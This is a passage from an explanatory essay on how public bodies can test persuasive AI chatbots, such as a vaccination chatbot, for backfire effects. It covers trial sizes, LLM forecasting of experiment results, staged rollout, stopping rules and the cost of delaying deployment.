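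The gloomy message also lowered policy support among people who doubted climate change, but it made even these doubters more willing to share the climate fact.

The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have had less time left for it. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some harmful effects remained, but five of the other interventions appeared to increase tree planting. This analysis was exploratory, and the tree task always came last, when people were most tired. A deployer should still take the possibility seriously. If a parent has ten minutes and the chatbot uses nine of them, she may not have time to book an appointment, even if it convinced her.

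Tournaments can also identify popular methods that don't work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people their carbon footprint failed to change their behaviour, though the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote this method.

The message that wins a tournament does so partly by luck. If 11 messages were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 1 point, the top one would look about 1.6 points better than it really was, on average. The deployer should therefore test the winner again with new people.

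Chance is an even bigger problem for anyone looking for the best message for each audience. Testing 11 interventions in 63 countries on four outcomes involves 2,772 comparisons, and about 139 would be statistically significant even if no intervention had any effect. Vlasceanu and colleagues offer a public web tool for exploring such results, but they advise checking the sample sizes and testing any local strategy before using it.

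### Can anyone predict a backfire?

Most of this testing is necessary because experts can't reliably tell in advance which messages will backfire. In an experiment linked to the climate tournament, academics and members of the public predicted its results for American participants. The academics were better than the public at predicting effects on beliefs and policy support, but neither group predicted effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work.

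AI systems might do better. A researcher can have a language model answer a survey as thousands of imaginary people would, with and without seeing the message, or can describe the experiment and ask the model to forecast the result.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a large test of simulated participants by Hewitt and colleagues. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects in American survey experiments and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. However, the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. A deployer would most need these predictions, because a campaign takes place in the field and a backfire may be confined to one group.

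Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tried to reproduce the climate tournament with participants simulated by three small, older models. The simulated answers were about as realistic as those from ordinary statistical regressions. But the estimates of each message's effect were off by about 9 points on average, roughly twice the error of the regressions. Even the best messages moved beliefs and policy support by only 2 or 3 points.

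As a check, Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite case. The simulated participants' attitudes generally shifted as expected, but their predicted behaviour moved in no consistent direction. The models also predicted that people who believe in climate change would act on that belief much more reliably than the real participants did. A simulation like this would probably miss a message that improves attitudes while discouraging action.

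Forecasting with current models works much better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of studies, most of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Half of GPT-6 Astra's 862 forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. Predicting no effect every time would have nearly doubled the average squared error. The models she examined also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well.

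This impressive result makes forecasts a cheap way to decide which messages deserve a trial. It is much weaker evidence that AI can predict backfire, because Vivalt's sample contained relatively few bad outcomes and the models seldom forecast one. A model could score well by predicting small benefits almost everywhere. Testing models on famous failures such as Scared Straight would not show whether they can predict backfire, since those cases are probably in their training data.

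Prediction accuracy may also depend on the topic. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of 276 published field experiments with 78% accuracy. They found that experiments on ethnicity, ethical dilemmas and social norms could be much harder to predict, and many prosocial campaigns concern social norms.

A deployer should therefore investigate any forecast of harm and run the trial even when the forecast is favourable.

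### How large a trial needs to be

Suppose the health department's chatbot raises the intention to vaccinate by 3 points on a 100-point scale among 90% of parents and lowers it by 12 points among the other 10%. The average effect is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 12 = 1.5 points, which looks like a small success.

The number of parents needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much parents' answers vary. A common formula for the number in each of two equal groups is:

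n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points.

| What the researchers look for | Size of the difference | Parents needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect on all parents | +1.5 points | About 4,360 |
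| The effect on the harmed parents, if the researchers can identify them beforehand | −12 points | About 690, of whom 69 belong to the harmed tenth |
| The effect on the most sceptical fifth, if half of them are harmed | −4.5 points | About 2,400, of whom 485 are sceptics |
| A wider spread of answers, if nobody knows who is harmed | Standard deviation rises from 25 to 25.4 | About 31,000 |

If the researchers know which parents are at risk, the harm is easier to detect than the average benefit. It is eight times as large, so a trial needs only 1/64 as many people, all from the affected group. If the researchers have only a rough guess about who is at risk, detecting the harm is harder but still manageable. Without any guess, they can only check whether the chatbot has made parents' answers more varied. That takes an enormous trial, which would show that parents reacted differently from one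 another but not which of them the chatbot harmed.

Testers can use the dark logic model to choose which groups to check for harm. They should keep the list short, since each extra group adds to the risk of a chance result. If an unexpected group looks harmed, testers should check the finding in a second trial before blaming the chatbot.

Researchers can also need fewer parents if they ask for a rating both before and after the conversation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, detecting the average effect takes about 1,570 parents per group instead of 4,360. But asking beforehand raises the subject with parents who had not been thinking about it.

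### What to measure, and for how long

The control group should get whatever the chatbot would replace, such as the existing leaflet. The trial should count vaccinations or appointments as well as opinions, because effects on opinions and actions can differ, as they did in the petition experiments. It should also include people who quit the conversation.

Tests should measure side effects as well as the intended effect. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had Americans discuss political issues with an AI to reduce hostility between the two sides. When participants argued for their own view and the AI presented the other side, their hostility fell. But their support for democratic norms also fell compared with people who had defended their view in an essay without AI. The essay groups had only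 58 people in total, so the evidence of harm is weak, but a study that measured only hostility would have missed it.

The same experiment suggests that some effects appear late. People who argued against their own view with the AI did not become generally more likely to see things from others' perspective during the first session, but an exploratory analysis found that they scored slightly higher two weeks later. This effect was beneficial, but a harmful one could be delayed in the same way. In the anti-drug campaign, signs of harm appeared a year or more after teenagers recalled seeing the adverts.

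How long to follow up depends on the decision. For the HPV vaccine, follow-up should last long enough for a parent to book and attend an appointment, and for the department to see whether she brings her child back for other vaccines. A year would be reasonable.

A trial in calm conditions may also be a poor guide to how a chatbot will perform in a public dispute. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities (2026)* reports that 34.4% of people in the control group reversed a mistaken view about economics after talking to a chatbot, compared with 22.1% of those who had first received a strong warning that it was politically biased. If opponents are likely to attack a department's chatbot as propaganda, the department can show some participants that attack first and see whether the conversation still helps.

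### Releasing the chatbot in stages

A successful trial can miss rare harms. If 1,000 parents use the chatbot and the true rate of serious harm is 0.3%, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so when no cases occur, statisticians treat 0.3% as a reasonable upper limit. They can estimate this limit for a trial with no cases by dividing three by the number of people observed.

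If 10 million people each have one conversation, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 people harmed. The true number may well be zero, and the trial does not give the department enough data to tell which is right. To lower the limit to 100 people in 10 million, the department would need to observe 300,000 people and find no cases.

No department will run a trial that large before launch, but it can get the same information by expanding in steps. After 1,000 conversations without harm, it might offer the chatbot to 10,000 people, of whom up to about 30 could plausibly be harmed. If nobody is, the upper limit on the rate of harm falls to 0.03%, which is about 30 people in a stage of 100,000. Growing tenfold each time keeps that number at about 30 per stage, whereas going straight from 1,000 people to 10 million could harm up to about 30,000 at once.

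Expanding in stages works only if the department would notice harm. The Tessa case showed that waiting for complaints is not enough, so staff must review conversations for signs of harm and, with consent, contact some users later. If the stages are a month apart, harm that takes a year to appear will not show up between them, so the department should keep following the early users while it expands.

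During each stage, the department should also keep showing the existing page to a random control group. If 10,000 of 100,000 visitors see the existing page and about 5% of visitors' children are vaccinated, the comparison will be accurate to within roughly half a percentage point.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

A stopping rule sets out in advance what results would make the deployer pause or close the chatbot. Without one, people who have spent a year building it will be tempted to explain away each bad sign. The health department's rule might have three parts:

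- If a reviewer confirms that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, staff switch it off the same day and find out why.
- If vaccination in the chatbot group falls more than 1 percentage point below the rate in the held-back group, the department stops adding users.
- Someone who did not build the chatbot and does not depend on it for funding decides whether it may resume.

Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If a chatbot has no effect and the department applies the usual 5% test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The correction makes sense for a decision to close the chatbot permanently, but it delays a response to real harm. A pause usually does little harm because visitors can go back to the old page, so a department can reasonably pause on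 weaker evidence than it would require for closure.

The department should not apply the same standard to good news. If early results look excellent, it should still not expand ahead of schedule, because estimates from small early samples are often too high and the safety limit depends on how many people have used the chatbot, not on how well it persuades them.

### After the launch

A supplier can change a chatbot after the trial, as happened with Tessa, so the contract should require notice of any change and let the deployer keep the old version until it has checked the new one.

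A full trial after every update would be impractical, so the deployer can keep a set of difficult messages from earlier users, with identifying details removed, and send them to each new version. It can collect 100,000 replies in about a day, have another AI flag suspicious ones, and have staff read those and a random sample of the rest. If the replies are acceptable, the deployer can give the new version to a small random share of visitors and compare them with visitors using the old one.

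By the rule of three, 100,000 clean replies would put the rate of dangerous replies below 0.003%. But this holds only for messages like those in the set, and only if the checks catch dangerous replies. Stored messages also can't show how a real person would respond to the new version.

Wardle and colleagues ask researchers to publish their prompts, system instructions and model versions, and to check whether results hold across several of them. They also want researchers to preregister their prompts and their plans for analysing the transcripts. A public body has even more reason to preregister, because its supporters may otherwise report only the outcomes that improved.

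Publication should not depend on the result, and the people who run the campaign should not control publication. The California prison programme shows what can happen when they do. In the US anti-drug campaign, outside evaluators and auditors published findings that the campaign's managers rejected. Wardle and colleagues also propose an independent advisory board to consider whether researchers should try to persuade people on a given topic at all. Such a board could review the dark logic model and the stopping rule before the trial begins.

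A deployer that publishes its results should not publish every conversation. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and families, and Wardle and colleagues point out that the details can identify them even without a name. The deployer can instead publish its instructions, numbers and analysis, and let independent researchers read the transcripts under confidentiality rules.

### The cost of waiting

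The main objection to this testing is that people who could have benefited from the chatbot go without it in the meantime. A chatbot that would have persuaded a mother in March cannot help her if the department is still testing it in June. Critics may also ask why the chatbot needs a year of checks when the department prints leaflets without any.

Suppose 100,000 parents a month would use the chatbot and it would raise vaccination by 1.2 percentage points, as the chatbot and reminders did in the Chinese trial. A three-month delay would then mean roughly 3,600 fewer vaccinations in that period, though many parents would still vaccinate later.

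Now suppose the chatbot lowers vaccination by 1.2 points, perhaps because people use it instead of a better page. If the department launches it without a test and nobody notices for five years, 72,000 children miss a vaccination. Under these assumptions, a three-month test that would catch the problem is worthwhile if the chance of a backfire is above about 5%. If the department would notice within six months anyway, only 7,200 children miss one, and the test is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in three.

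The answer therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone would notice a mistake. Texas showed death counts on its highway signs for about eight years before researchers released evidence of harm. A held-back group can cut that time to months, so it is usually the last part of testing a deployer should give up. Holding back a group also reduces the harm from delay, since everyone else gets the chatbot immediately.

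The comparison with leaflets is partly fair, and some leaflets do deserve a trial. But staff can check a whole leaflet in advance, and it is much easier to randomly assign visitors to a chatbot or a web page than to a poster.

AI is improving so quickly that the supplier may replace the model before a year-long trial ends, leaving the deployer with results for a chatbot that is no longer in use. The deployer can deal with this by testing two things separately. The first is whether the model gives dangerous answers. This can change with each version, but the deployer can check it in days. The second is whether it is a good idea to raise vaccination with parents who came for something else. This depends more on the parents than on the model, so evidence from an older model remains useful, though a much more persuasive model could change the answer.

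The objection to testing first is strongest in an emergency. If measles is spreading through a city, every week that testing delays the launch means more infections. Within days, the health department could launch a chatbot that uses text its doctors have already approved to answer questions, without trying to persuade anyone. Meanwhile, the department could test a persuasive version on a small share of users. The need for speed is a reason to start with the safest version, but measurement still matters because a backfire would also do more damage during an outbreak.

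### When a lighter test is enough

The amount of testing should depend on how bad the harm could be, how many people would use the chatbot, and how easily they could undo what it led them to do. For example, a small blood bank might use a chatbot to remind 2,000 regular donors to give blood, all of whom asked for reminders. These donors already support the cause, they can ignore a message, and staff screen them before they give blood. The blood bank could assign someone to read the first 200 conversations. It could also keep sending the old email to a random half of the donors for a few months, then compare how many in each half donate and unsubscribe.

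A small number of users doesn't by itself justify a light test. If 1,000 conversations pass without serious harm, the upper limit of 0.3% means at most about six of the 2,000 donors. That would be a minor problem if those six were only annoyed, but a serious one if they were in a suicidal crisis and got bad advice. Chatbots that talk to people in crisis, discuss drugs with children or advise people on their weight need thorough testing even if they will have only 2,000 users.

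A deployer can also rely partly on someone else's trial. If it uses the same model and instructions for the same kind of audience, it may need only a short check and a held-back group. Small charities could therefore share the cost of one good trial, but they should first check that their audience matches the one in the trial, which was not the case for Tessa.
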